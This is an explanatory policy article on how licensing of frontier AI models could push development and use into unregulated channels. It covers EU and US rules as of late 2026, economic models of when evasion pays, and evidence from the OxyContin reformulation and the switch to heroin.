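# How strict licensing of AI models could drive development into unregulated channels

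## What licensing frontier AI means and what lies outside it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A licensing regime for frontier models makes it unlawful to train, use, release or sell access to one without prior government permission. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has written such a regime into law, though both have rules that overlap with one. Some commentators think the American government already runs one in practice.

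The argument for licensing is that it requires a check before harm can occur. One argument against it is the risk of leakage. If permission is slow, costly or uncertain, people may turn to models and places that the licensing authority cannot supervise. An unregulated channel is any route by which people develop or use AI outside the licensing regime, whether or not they break the law.

Discussions of leakage often confuse users switching to unlicensed models with developers continuing frontier work out of the regulator's sight. Either can happen without the other. For example, most of a country's programmers could move to a free foreign model while every large training run in the country stayed under licence. A large project could also go unreported in a country where every customer used licensed products.

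### From chips to users

To build a frontier model, a developer first needs clusters of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and many rent from cloud companies (Smith, 2024, *Licensing Frontier AI Development*).

The developer then trains the model, which starts as a large structure of random numbers with no abilities. The developer runs enormous amounts of data through it, and a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers to make the model's predictions slightly better. These numbers are called parameters, or weights, and anyone with the file that contains them and enough hardware can run the model. The computing power used for training is called compute. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication.

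After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller sets of examples. This can teach it to follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. Employees and contractors try it out, and by then the model may already be doing useful work inside the company.

The developer can offer the finished model to the public in two ways. It can keep the weights (the model's trained parameters) on its own servers and sell access through a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. This allows the developer to watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Smith gives Meta's Llama models as an example of such open-weight models. The developer cannot recall copies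 that other people have already downloaded.

### Where a licence can attach

A government could require a licence before training, before use inside the company, before release of the weights, or before sale of access. Smith adds an earlier point, the computing cluster, and gives the example of OpenAI, which trained ChatGPT on Microsoft's hardware. Under a full set of licences, Microsoft would hold one for its data centre, and OpenAI would apply for one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A government could instead issue a single licence at the start, with conditions that apply for the life of the model. Or it could require a licence only for deployment, and refuse it to any developer that could not show it had trained the model safely and securely.

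Most licences in other industries apply when a product reaches the public. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons for licensing AI models earlier. Somebody may steal or leak a model before its release. Companies also use models internally and test them on paid crowdworkers well before launch, so no sharp line divides development from deployment. And a developer may never intend to release a model broadly. It may instead use the model to produce intellectual property and sell that, which a licence on release would not cover.

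Requiring developers to apply for a licence before training a model gives the regulator early knowledge of who is building what. Anderljung and colleagues suggested making licences conditional on security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. They also wanted subsidies for smaller developers, so that the cost of compliance would not shut out new entrants.

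Each choice leaves a different gap. In *Governing AI R&D*, for instance, Mark and Scher (2025) study "approval regulation", a licensing and certification scheme that requires approval for training, releasing weights and providing API access. They list no separate approval for use inside the company, so under a scheme that followed their list, a developer with permission to train a model could use it internally without further approval.

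Many proposals would attach the licence to the model, often one above a compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) instead proposed regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, as American law does in financial services and insurance, where risky products change quickly. This approach should cope better with a new training method that needs less compute, but it would do little about a developer too small or obscure for the regulator to have noticed.

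### Registration, reporting and liability

Under licensing, a developer must get approval before it can proceed. Under registration, it only has to tell the government what it is building and can then carry on. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, treats registration of frontier models as infrastructure that a state needs before it can make and apply rules of any kind. Reporting is a continuing duty to hand over information, such as test results or news of a serious accident. Under liability alone, a company needs no permission and files nothing, but it pays damages if a court holds it responsible for harm its model caused.

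Anderljung and colleagues also describe a middle option between liability and licensing, in which a supervisory authority sets binding safety standards and punishes breaches afterwards with fines, bad publicity or exclusion from the market. The European Union has chosen a similar approach.

In practice, licensing overlaps with registration and reporting. A licensing authority needs both, and some advocates of licensing use "register" and "license" almost interchangeably. A usable test is that a rule, whatever its title, is a licence if a developer breaks the law by going ahead without an answer from the government.

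Regulators license drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants at different stages. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, the drug must go through laboratory research, clinical trials and a review by the Food and Drug Administration. Safety monitoring continues after sales begin. For aircraft, Mark and Scher explain that the Federal Aviation Administration issues one certificate for the design and another for manufacturing copies of it. Even an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before its test flights. The builder of a nuclear plant needs a construction permit and a separate licence to operate.

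The nuclear pattern is the closest to an AI regime that covers both training and release. The aircraft pattern includes a manufacturing step that has no real counterpart in AI, because copying a file of weights doesn't require a factory.

### The proposals of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in July 2023 with 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. They argued that such models were hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread fast enough for people to get round the safeguards. This last reason is a version of the leakage problem, which was therefore part of the case for regulation from the start.

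Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They wrote that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They put more weight on developing safety standards and giving regulators better information, which could begin at once.

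Two months later the senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a legislative framework with fewer reservations. The text from Blumenthal's office would require companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, developers would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. The senators also wanted legal liability, including a right for private citizens to sue, and export controls to keep advanced models from China and Russia.

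Congress has not enacted the framework, which used GPT-4 as its example. GPT-4 was the best model on the market in 2023, but by late 2026 a licensing requirement set at that level would cover a great many models, including some that are free to download.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act ties duties to two levels of training compute. At the lower level, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate either language or images or video from text. Its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

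A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with one billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under that threshold.

The second threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is a hundred times higher, and a model that crosses it is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model against deliberate attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

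The provider gives notice and does not have to wait for approval, so none of this amounts to a licence. The Commission's powers over providers, which it has held since 2 August 2026, apply after the fact. Christoph (2026) sets out the sequence in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to source code. It can then require the provider to fix a problem or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

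The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would exceed €9 billion. It is uncertain whether the office will use these powers much. Christoph thinks it has far too few staff for the job, and officials prefer to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the Wilson Sonsini law firm's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

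American policy is harder to describe because part of it is secret. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The American threshold is therefore based on measured cyber ability, while the European one is based mainly on the amount of compute.

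Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under a further clause, this cannot be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The administration finished the framework in August but had not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the legal publication Lawfare. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the argument more fully, based on two government interventions. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department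 used export controls to force two of Anthropic's Claude models out of public use. Two weeks after that, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and had to wait for approval in July to launch it broadly.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress shares this diagnosis with some on the right. A commentator in *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already called the order an involuntary preapproval regime. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* uses similar language and notes that California, New York and Illinois have meanwhile passed frontier AI laws.

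"Licensing" describes the order's effect better than its legal form. The order does not make it an offence to release a model without asking, but a company that expects an export-control order if it ignores a request will ask first. A month's delay affects the company the same way whether or not the process is called licensing. In a 2024 memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, LawAI had already listed the export regulations among the existing powers that could serve part of this purpose, though it judged that a robust licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation.

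### Five routes around a licence

These are the main unregulated channels that a licensing regime would leave open or create:

1. Users can switch to models that need no licence, whether less capable commercial products or open-weight models from abroad.
2. Developers can build on released weights, adapting a downloaded model to their own purposes without a large training run.
3. A developer can train a frontier model covertly, hiding the compute or splitting it up so that no regulator learns of the run.
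4. A company can move its training, or its customers' access, to a country with lighter rules, a practice known as jurisdictional arbitrage.
5. A company can develop a powerful model and use it internally without disclosing that it exists.

Switching to an unlicensed model is lawful in most countries because the rules bind developers and sellers rather than customers. According to the European Commission, European law also exempts open-weight providers from some paperwork if they release the model under a genuinely free licence and it does not carry systemic risk.

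People who modify a downloaded model are also mostly exempt. They take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far beyond ordinary fine-tuning.

The American framework apparently has the same gap. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported that it would not apply to open-weight models. They relied on three unnamed people familiar with the policy, and outsiders cannot verify the report without the policy's text.

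"Underground" is often the wrong word for AI activity outside a licence, because it suggests a black market, where the trade itself is illegal. A secret training run in a country that requires a licence for it could fit that description. Other activity would belong to a grey market, where lawful goods are traded through sellers or routes that the maker or regulator has not authorised. An example is reselling accounts for a licensed model in a country its developer does not serve.

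But a bank that replaces a licensed American model with a free Chinese one is in neither market. It has openly changed supplier, and the licensing authority has no offence to investigate. To stop the bank, a government would have to forbid the use of particular models, which is much more intrusive than licensing the companies that make them.

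## The argument that strict rules push activity outside them, and its economics

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious actors can ignore a licence requirement and train a model anyway. The state then has to find unlicensed training runs itself, for instance by making data centres report customers who use unusual amounts of computing power.

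Narayanan and Kapoor expected licensing to become harder to enforce every year, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. They noted that training an image classifier of fixed quality became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, which means the cost halved about every 15 months. If language models followed the same path, a training run that cost $100 million would cost $1 million eight and a half years later, and far more people could afford it. They concluded that licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time". Meanwhile, a few licence-holders would dominate the market, and thousands of products built on their models would share the same security flaws.

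The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would itself create demand for ways round it. The public would reach the best models only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while a few companies held the weights. As the models became more powerful, everyone else would want the full version more and try harder to buy, steal or train one. Howard also thought that governments could not enforce limits on compute, since volunteers can pool their gaming computers over the internet, though he admitted that organising this on a large scale would be difficult. He would regulate risky uses of AI, such as those in medicine, rather than the training of models.

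Koonin (2026), a physicist and former US energy official, makes a more recent version of this argument in *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution. He argues that banks cannot escape supervision because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI lab needs none of these and could "relocate, distribute, or open-source" if it found supervision intolerable. He also doubts that inspectors could find a hidden project the way they find a uranium enrichment plant, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a language model or forecasting the weather. Even so, he wants American labs to document their models' capabilities, test results and incidents for a government body. He thinks this would make them accountable at home, but that it should not be mistaken for control over the rest of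 the world.

These arguments are stronger for users and small developers than for frontier development. Koonin's example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on a rented cluster. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is below the European threshold for systemic risk, so a licensing regime with the same threshold wouldn't cover the model. The example shows that modest projects can go undetected, but not whether the largest ones can.

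Narayanan and Kapoor have since given a shorter estimate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which they wrote before the executive order of June 2026, puts the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Their earlier estimate measured something different, how long it takes for too many people to be able to afford a given level of ability. The later one is harder for advocates of licensing to answer because it doesn't depend on anyone breaking the law. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that to hold back a dangerous capability, a government would have to license releases and also restrict open-weight models, perhaps even API access. They would rather work on resilience, such as finding software flaws in hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps wherever the model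 came from.

### Can a rule be both unenforceable and stifling?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, saw a contradiction in the 2023 argument. If nobody can enforce licensing, it should not do much to suppress competition. "Either you are stifling the competition or you're not," Mowshowitz (2023) wrote in *AI #16*. He allowed one exception, in which the rules harm other developers "but not enough" to prevent the danger. He also complained that the points about market concentration and shared security flaws did not address people's reasons for fearing extinction.

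The exception applies more widely than he suggests, because a rule does not affect everyone equally. A company with an office, investors and paying customers cannot easily hide and will bear the whole burden, while an anonymous group may bear none of it. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) recounts, for example, that most legal brewers and distillers left the trade under American Prohibition, and firms that were better at evading or bribing the police took their place. The law largely failed to stop these new firms.

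Mowshowitz's objection does count against a stronger claim, that licensing would both leave outsiders free to build whatever they like and give incumbents control of the most powerful technology. If outsiders could freely build models as capable as the incumbents' best, the incumbents would have competitors, and their only advantage would be with customers who insist on a lawful supplier.

A reader commented under the post that making models harder to use legally reduces the number of users but raises the proportion of the remaining users who are breaking the law. Suppose that 100 people use a model before the rule, two of them unlawfully, and that 60 use one afterwards, 12 of them unlawfully. Total use falls by 40%, but the unlawful share rises from 2% to 20%. The commenter, who had American opioid policy in mind, doubted that computing power would be any easier to control than opioids if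 better algorithms greatly reduced the amount needed.

### When it pays to stay legal

Becker and colleagues give a way to work out when rules become too strict. Their model, developed for the American war on drugs, begins with the price at which an illegal supplier can break even.

Let c be the cost of producing one unit legally. An illegal producer pays this plus an avoidance cost, A, for hiding the operation, using clumsier methods and doing without courts to enforce contracts. With probability p the authorities catch the producer, confiscate the unit and impose a penalty, F. For every unit made, the producer therefore expects to spend c + A + pF, but only a fraction 1 − p of the units reach a buyer. The break-even price is

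(c + A + pF) / (1 − p).

Becker and colleagues rewrite this using the odds of capture, θ = p/(1 − p), which gives

illegal price = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF.

A licensed producer pays c plus the licence burden, L. This is everything the licence costs per unit of output, including fees, testing, delay, uncertainty and forgone features. Producing legally is at least as cheap as producing illegally while c + L is no higher than the illegal price, or

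L ≤ A + θ(c + A + F).

The right-hand side is the heaviest burden a licence can impose before some producers would do better without one. Becker and colleagues make the same comparison with a tax in place of L.

Suppose that legal production costs 100, hiding adds 20, the chance of capture is 0.2 and the penalty is 200. The odds of capture are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the limit is 20 + 0.25 × 320 = 100. Producers will still apply for a licence that doubles the cost of the product. If the activity is easy to conceal, so that hiding adds only 2 and the chance of capture is 0.02, the limit drops to about 8.

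| Case | A | p | F | Illegal price | Highest tolerable L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to hide | 20 | 0.2 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Easy to hide | 2 | 0.02 | 200 | about 108 | about 8 |
| Costly to hide, rarely caught | 20 | 0.02 | 200 | about 127 | about 27 |
| Cheap to hide, often caught | 2 | 0.2 | 200 | 177.5 | 77.5 |
| Easy to hide, much larger penalty | 2 | 0.02 | 4,700 | 200 | 100 |

With these numbers, most of the difference comes from detection, so a regulator who raised the chance of capture back to 0.2 and changed nothing else would remove most of it. A regulator who could raise only the penalty would have to make it more than 23 times larger. Even that is optimistic, because the table holds A and p fixed. In Becker and colleagues' model, producers respond to heavier penalties by spending more on avoidance, which makes them harder to catch.

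The formula also covers a developer who moves abroad. If the licensing country's law doesn't apply there, p is zero and the limit falls to A, which here is the cost of moving, including any lost customers.

### Heavy burdens and matching enforcement

Becker and colleagues argue that a high tax or strict rule does not necessarily create a black market, contrary to a common claim. Whatever the level of a tax, they argue, the government can raise detection and punishment until the untaxed product costs more than the taxed one. Nobody then has a reason to produce underground, and the state pays only the ongoing cost of keeping the threat credible. In their model, a burden drives producers out of the legal market only when enforcement is too weak to offset it.

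Becker and colleagues assume that the government can choose whatever punishments it needs. But some offenders are "judgment proof", the legal term for people who have no money to pay a fine, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the state would have to imprison them or impose another costly sanction. An anonymous group that posts a model online is even harder to punish. Lawmakers also cap fines for companies that could pay more, as the EU AI Act does.

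A licence also differs from a tax in the revenue it raises. The argument that a tax beats prohibition relies partly on the government being able to spend that revenue elsewhere. A licence fee works the same way, but a month of delay or a useful feature left out raises no revenue. Most of L may therefore be a real cost to society, which has to be justified by safer models. Becker and colleagues' point about enforcement still holds, since a producer comparing two costs doesn't care who receives the money.

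### How much users respond to price

The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1%. Demand is inelastic when ε is between 0 and −1, meaning that purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises. Becker and colleagues show that when enforcement raises suppliers' costs by a small percentage, total spending on the good changes by (1 + ε) times that percentage.

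For illegal drugs they take ε to be about −0.5, but stress that good data are scarce. A 10% rise in suppliers' costs then cuts consumption by about 5% and raises total spending by about 5%. In a competitive market without profits, that spending equals the value of the resources used to supply the drug. A crackdown therefore reduces consumption but draws more money and labour into the trade.

They conclude that even if enforcement cost the state nothing, reducing consumption would be a mistake when demand is inelastic, unless an extra unit did society more harm than good overall. The exact condition for intervention is that the ratio of the extra unit's net social value to its price is below 1 + 1/ε, where ε is the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of −0.5 the threshold is −1, so the harm to other people has to be more than twice what the drug is worth to the user. At −1.5 the threshold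 is one third, and intervention can be worthwhile even when the good has some positive social value.

Published estimates of how much AI use responds to price disagree. *State of AI* (2026) studied usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to many companies' models. It found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from the same marketplace and found an elasticity slightly beyond −1, which means a 10% lower price went with slightly over 10% more use.

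The two studies measured different things. The first compares models with one another, and because better models tend to cost more, their quality masks some of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues looked at day-to-day price changes among companies hosting the same model. Customers can switch hosts without giving up anything important, so this second figure probably overstates how far use would fall if every host raised its price together. Demand for AI as a whole is likely to be inelastic in the short run, but neither figure is good enough to use in a policy calculation.

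If demand for AI is inelastic, a licence that made all AI somewhat more expensive would hardly reduce its use. That would be a serious failing in a drug war, which aims to cut consumption. Licensing frontier models aims mainly to make them safer, and most of its advocates would be content if people used licensed models as much as before. For them, the elasticity of substitution between licensed and unlicensed models matters more, because users who barely respond to the general price of AI may still switch in large numbers to a cheaper unlicensed model.

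### Where AI differs from a drug market

Becker and colleagues mostly assume many competing producers with the same constant cost per unit. Frontier AI has few producers, and a regulator can watch a few large companies more easily than thousands of small ones. A company with market power can also charge more than its costs and pay for some of the licence out of its profits. It may stay licensed well beyond the limit in the formula because it has a profitable business to lose.

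Becker and colleagues advise the police to concentrate on marginal suppliers, who are often small and financially weak, because those suppliers set the market price. An AI regulator worried about catastrophic misuse would instead start with the developer with the most capable model, regardless of that developer's effect on prices.

Copying is a bigger difference between AI models and drugs. A drug dealer has to produce or buy every gram, whereas most of the cost of an AI model comes before the first customer arrives. Suppose that 80 of the licensed company's unit cost of 100 goes towards recovering the cost of training, and 20 towards running the model. Someone who has stolen the weights pays only the 20. With the easy-to-hide figures from the table, the thief's break-even price is about 27. The licensed company's 100 doesn't include any licence burden, so making the licence cheaper wouldn't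 close the gap. The company depends instead on keeping its weights secret and on customers who will not deal with a thief.

A licence also burdens small developers more than large ones. If it costs $10 million per model, a company with a million customers pays $10 per customer, while one with ten thousand pays $1,000. The same rule may be trivial for the largest developer and prohibitive for a newcomer, which supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about concentration.

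Penalties, too, can affect developers unevenly. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) analyses a rule that exempts open-source models, with one company building a general-purpose model and another adapting it to a particular task. The regulator can change the penalty for breaking the rule or the degree of openness required for the exemption. The initial quality of the first company's model determines which of these changes has a large effect on its release decision. Becker and colleagues' formula doesn't account for differences in quality because it assumes that every supplier sells the same product.

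### When the alternative is lawful

Buyers of AI care about quality, and many of the alternatives to a licensed model are perfectly legal. Becker and colleagues do not consider this case, but their comparison extends to it. A buyer now weighs a licensed model, priced at c + L, against a lawful substitute that is cheaper and perhaps worse. Call the extra amount that the licensed model is worth to this buyer the value gap. The buyer stays while

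L ≤ value gap − (c − substitute's price).

This assumes that the licensed company passes the whole burden on to its customers. The condition doesn't include the chance of being caught or the penalty, so more inspectors and larger fines do not affect whether it holds. The regulator can lighten the burden or widen the value gap, for example by running a licence that buyers trust as a sign of quality. If it does neither, it has to restrict the substitute.

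Demirer and colleagues estimated that open-weight models cost 87% to 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores. Suppose the licensed model costs 100 and the substitute costs 10. A company that values the licensed model at 150 more than the substitute will tolerate a licensing burden of up to 60. A company that values it at 95 more will switch once the burden exceeds 5, and one that values it at less than 90 more will already have switched.

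Yet most buyers had not switched to open models. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled about 80% of the text passing through OpenRouter, though they cost roughly six times as much as open ones. Demirer and colleagues found that the open-weight share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. They attribute the fall to popular new closed models, including a programming model from Elon Musk's xAI.

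The buyers who paid the higher price evidently thought the difference worth it, whether for ability that benchmarks miss, privacy or customer support. Their choice shows that the extra value to them was at least as large as the price difference, but not how much larger, which a regulator would need to know before adding to the price. Nagle and Yue also estimate that OpenRouter carried slightly under 1% of the whole market, and its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy. A bank with one supplier and a long contract would probably move more slowly. Demirer and colleagues found that even companies using several models on Microsoft's cloud service sent more than 90% of their traffic to a single model.

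People with undemanding tasks would probably leave first. Programmers on OpenRouter used models close to the frontier, while people doing translation or role-play used much weaker ones. Translation customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, so even a small surcharge would raise their price by a large percentage. Most of these people are of little concern to a regulator worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

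A lawful substitute can affect a licensed company even if no customers switch to it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open-weight models limit what closed providers can charge for a given quality, since customers could leave. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that is free to download, performed broadly as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at about a twentieth of the price. A licensed company facing such a rival may have to pay for its licence out of profits or its research budget. A regulator who watched only market shares would see no leakage, even though the company had less to spend on its next model.

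### Whether total harm falls

Some leakage is tolerable if licensing makes the remaining activity much safer. A simple calculation, again an extension of Becker and colleagues' work, shows how much. Let h0 be the average harm per unit of activity before licensing. Afterwards a share s of the activity stays inside the regime at harm h1, a share u moves outside at harm hU, and the rest stops. Licensing reduces total harm only if

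s·h1 + u·hU < h0.

Suppose that activity has an average harm of 1 before licensing. Under licensing, 70% of it stays and its average harm falls to 0.3, while 20% moves outside and 10% stops. The licensed activity then contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to total harm, so licensing increases total harm if the activity outside is more than (1 − 0.21)/0.2 = 3.95 times as harmful as the original average.

| Stays inside (s) | Moves outside (u) | Stops | Harm inside (h1) | Licensing fails once hU exceeds |
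|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.3 | 3.95 |
| 70% | 30% | none | 0.3 | 2.63 |
| 50% | 50% | none | 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.9 | 1.85 |

In the last row, no more developers have left the licensed sector, but the margin shrinks by more than half because the licence does little to make models safer. A licence that mostly adds paperwork can therefore do worse than a demanding one, even with the same leakage.

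The result depends on who moves outside the licensing system. Suppose that a fifth of users caused all the harm before licensing, and that they are the ones who leave. Their average harm was already 5, because they produced the whole total from 20% of the activity. If they carry on as before, total harm is still 0.2 × 5 = 1, and licensing has inconvenienced everyone else without reducing it. If they become even slightly more dangerous once the regulator can't see them, total harm rises. This illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point about malicious actors. The point applies less to accidents, because a careful developer who applies for a licence can still build something dangerous by mistake.

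Even a small share of activity moving outside the rules can matter when one copy of a model can do great damage. If only 1% moves outside and the other figures for licensed activity in the first row stay the same, licensing reduces total harm until that 1% is 79 times as harmful as the average before licensing. Unlicensed chatbots writing spam are unlikely to come close to that, but a single unlicensed frontier model with no safeguards against misuse might.

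## Drugs: restricted supply, licensed sale and the illegal market

Drug markets provide some of the best data on what people do when a legal product becomes harder to get. American agencies count overdose deaths by drug and by month, and they track legal shipments of opioids, the class of drugs that includes morphine and heroin. In August 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced OxyContin, a widely misused opioid painkiller, with a version that was harder to misuse, and economists have since worked out what many of its users did next. Cannabis is the reverse case, because Canada and California began to license a previously illegal trade and buyers could choose whether to switch to licensed sellers.

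The OxyContin case is evidence only about users. Purdue kept selling legally, so the case cannot show whether a leading producer would go into hiding to escape strict rules. Illegal cannabis producers do operate outside the law, but they are farms growing a crop that thousands of others could grow equally well, so they are a poor model for frontier AI developers.

### The OxyContin reformulation

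An OxyContin pill holds a large dose of the opioid oxycodone and releases it over 12 hours. People who crushed the original pill could snort or inject the whole dose at once. On 5 August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original pill without public notice, and four days later it began shipping one that turned gummy when crushed. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) uses insurance claims to confirm that the price hardly changed. For people who misused the drug, the change was therefore like a licence condition that removes a feature they value without changing the price.

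Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, according to *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018). Over the same years, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. The case is unusually good for studying how users respond to a restriction because Purdue was the only legal maker of the original pill, so no rival could supply it.

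### Dating the switch to heroin

Many other things changed in American drug policy around 2010, so Evans and colleagues let the data pick the turning point. For each candidate date c between the start of 2009 and the end of 2011, they fitted one curve to the period before c and another to the period after it:

before c: Y = γ + β₁(t − c) + β₂(t − c)²

from c on: Y = γ + α₁(t − c) + α₂(t − c)²

Y is the series under study, such as the monthly heroin death rate, and t is time. If nothing changed at c, the two curves should have the same coefficients (β₁ = α₁ and β₂ = α₂). An F-statistic measures how badly the data fit that assumption, and the date with the highest F is the most likely break.

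Heroin deaths broke from their trend in September 2010, the month after the reformulation. Oxycodone prescriptions broke from theirs in August, and oxycodone shipments did so in the same quarter. Evans and colleagues ran the same test on the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks, and none had a significant downward break in that quarter. A general crackdown on prescribing would probably have affected some of them.

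They then sorted the states into four groups by whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths had been above or below the median in 2008 and 2009. Shipments stood for how many people might need a substitute, and heroin deaths for how easily they could find heroin. Heroin deaths accelerated most in states where both measures were high. There, the monthly death rate began rising by an additional 0.0049 per 100,000 each month, enough to double the earlier rate of 0.083 in about a year and a half.

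Evans and colleagues' results don't fully support their abstract's conclusion that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death". When they tested heroin and other opioid deaths together, the most likely break in the trend was again August 2010, but the F-statistic was only 1.21, far too low to rule out no change. Failing to detect a net fall in deaths doesn't prove that there was none. In three of the four groups of states, combined deaths did grow more slowly after the reformulation. The exception was states with high oxycodone use and plenty of heroin, whose result differed significantly from that of states with high oxycodone use and little heroin. One-for-one replacement is therefore a fair description of what happened where heroin was already easy to buy, but it is doubtful elsewhere.

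The number of people misusing opioids of any kind probably fell, but deaths did not. Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.15% of recreational painkiller users die of an overdose each year, against 0.5% of heroin users. At those rates, if 30 of every 100 people who give up pills take up heroin, expected deaths stay the same (30 × 0.5% = 100 × 0.15%), which is the harm break-even described in the previous section. In a survey by Cicero and Ellis (2015) that Alpert and colleagues cite, a third of 153 OxyContin users had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of that third had chosen heroin. That is about 23% of the whole group, not far below the 30% break-even. The survey was small and drew on people in treatment, so it is only a rough guide.

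### Comparing states

Alpert and colleagues approached the question differently. Before 2010, the share of people who misused OxyContin in a given year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the reformulation caused the rise in heroin deaths, the states with the most misuse should have had the largest rise. They estimated

deaths in state s, year t = αₛ + γₜ + δₜ × (misuse in s before 2010) + error.

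The term αₛ removes permanent differences between states, and γₜ removes anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as a national fall in the price of heroin. The coefficient δₜ is the number of extra deaths per 100,000 in year t associated with each extra percentage point of earlier misuse. For heroin deaths, it was close to zero in every year before the reformulation, then rose sharply and was still rising in 2013.

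By 2013, each percentage point of earlier misuse predicted 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 and a fall in misuse of 0.8 percentage points. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the main result, about 3.1 additional heroin deaths per 100,000 for every percentage point of misuse that the new pill removed. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on the baseline years. Misuse fell by 0.8 points compared with 2008–2009 but by only 0.4 compared with earlier years, which would double the estimate.

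Alpert and colleagues also estimated that heroin deaths would have risen by 21% between 2010 and 2013 without the reformulation, compared with the actual 101%. They therefore attribute as much as 80% of the growth to the new pill. Their estimate is based on a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin, which no actual state matches.

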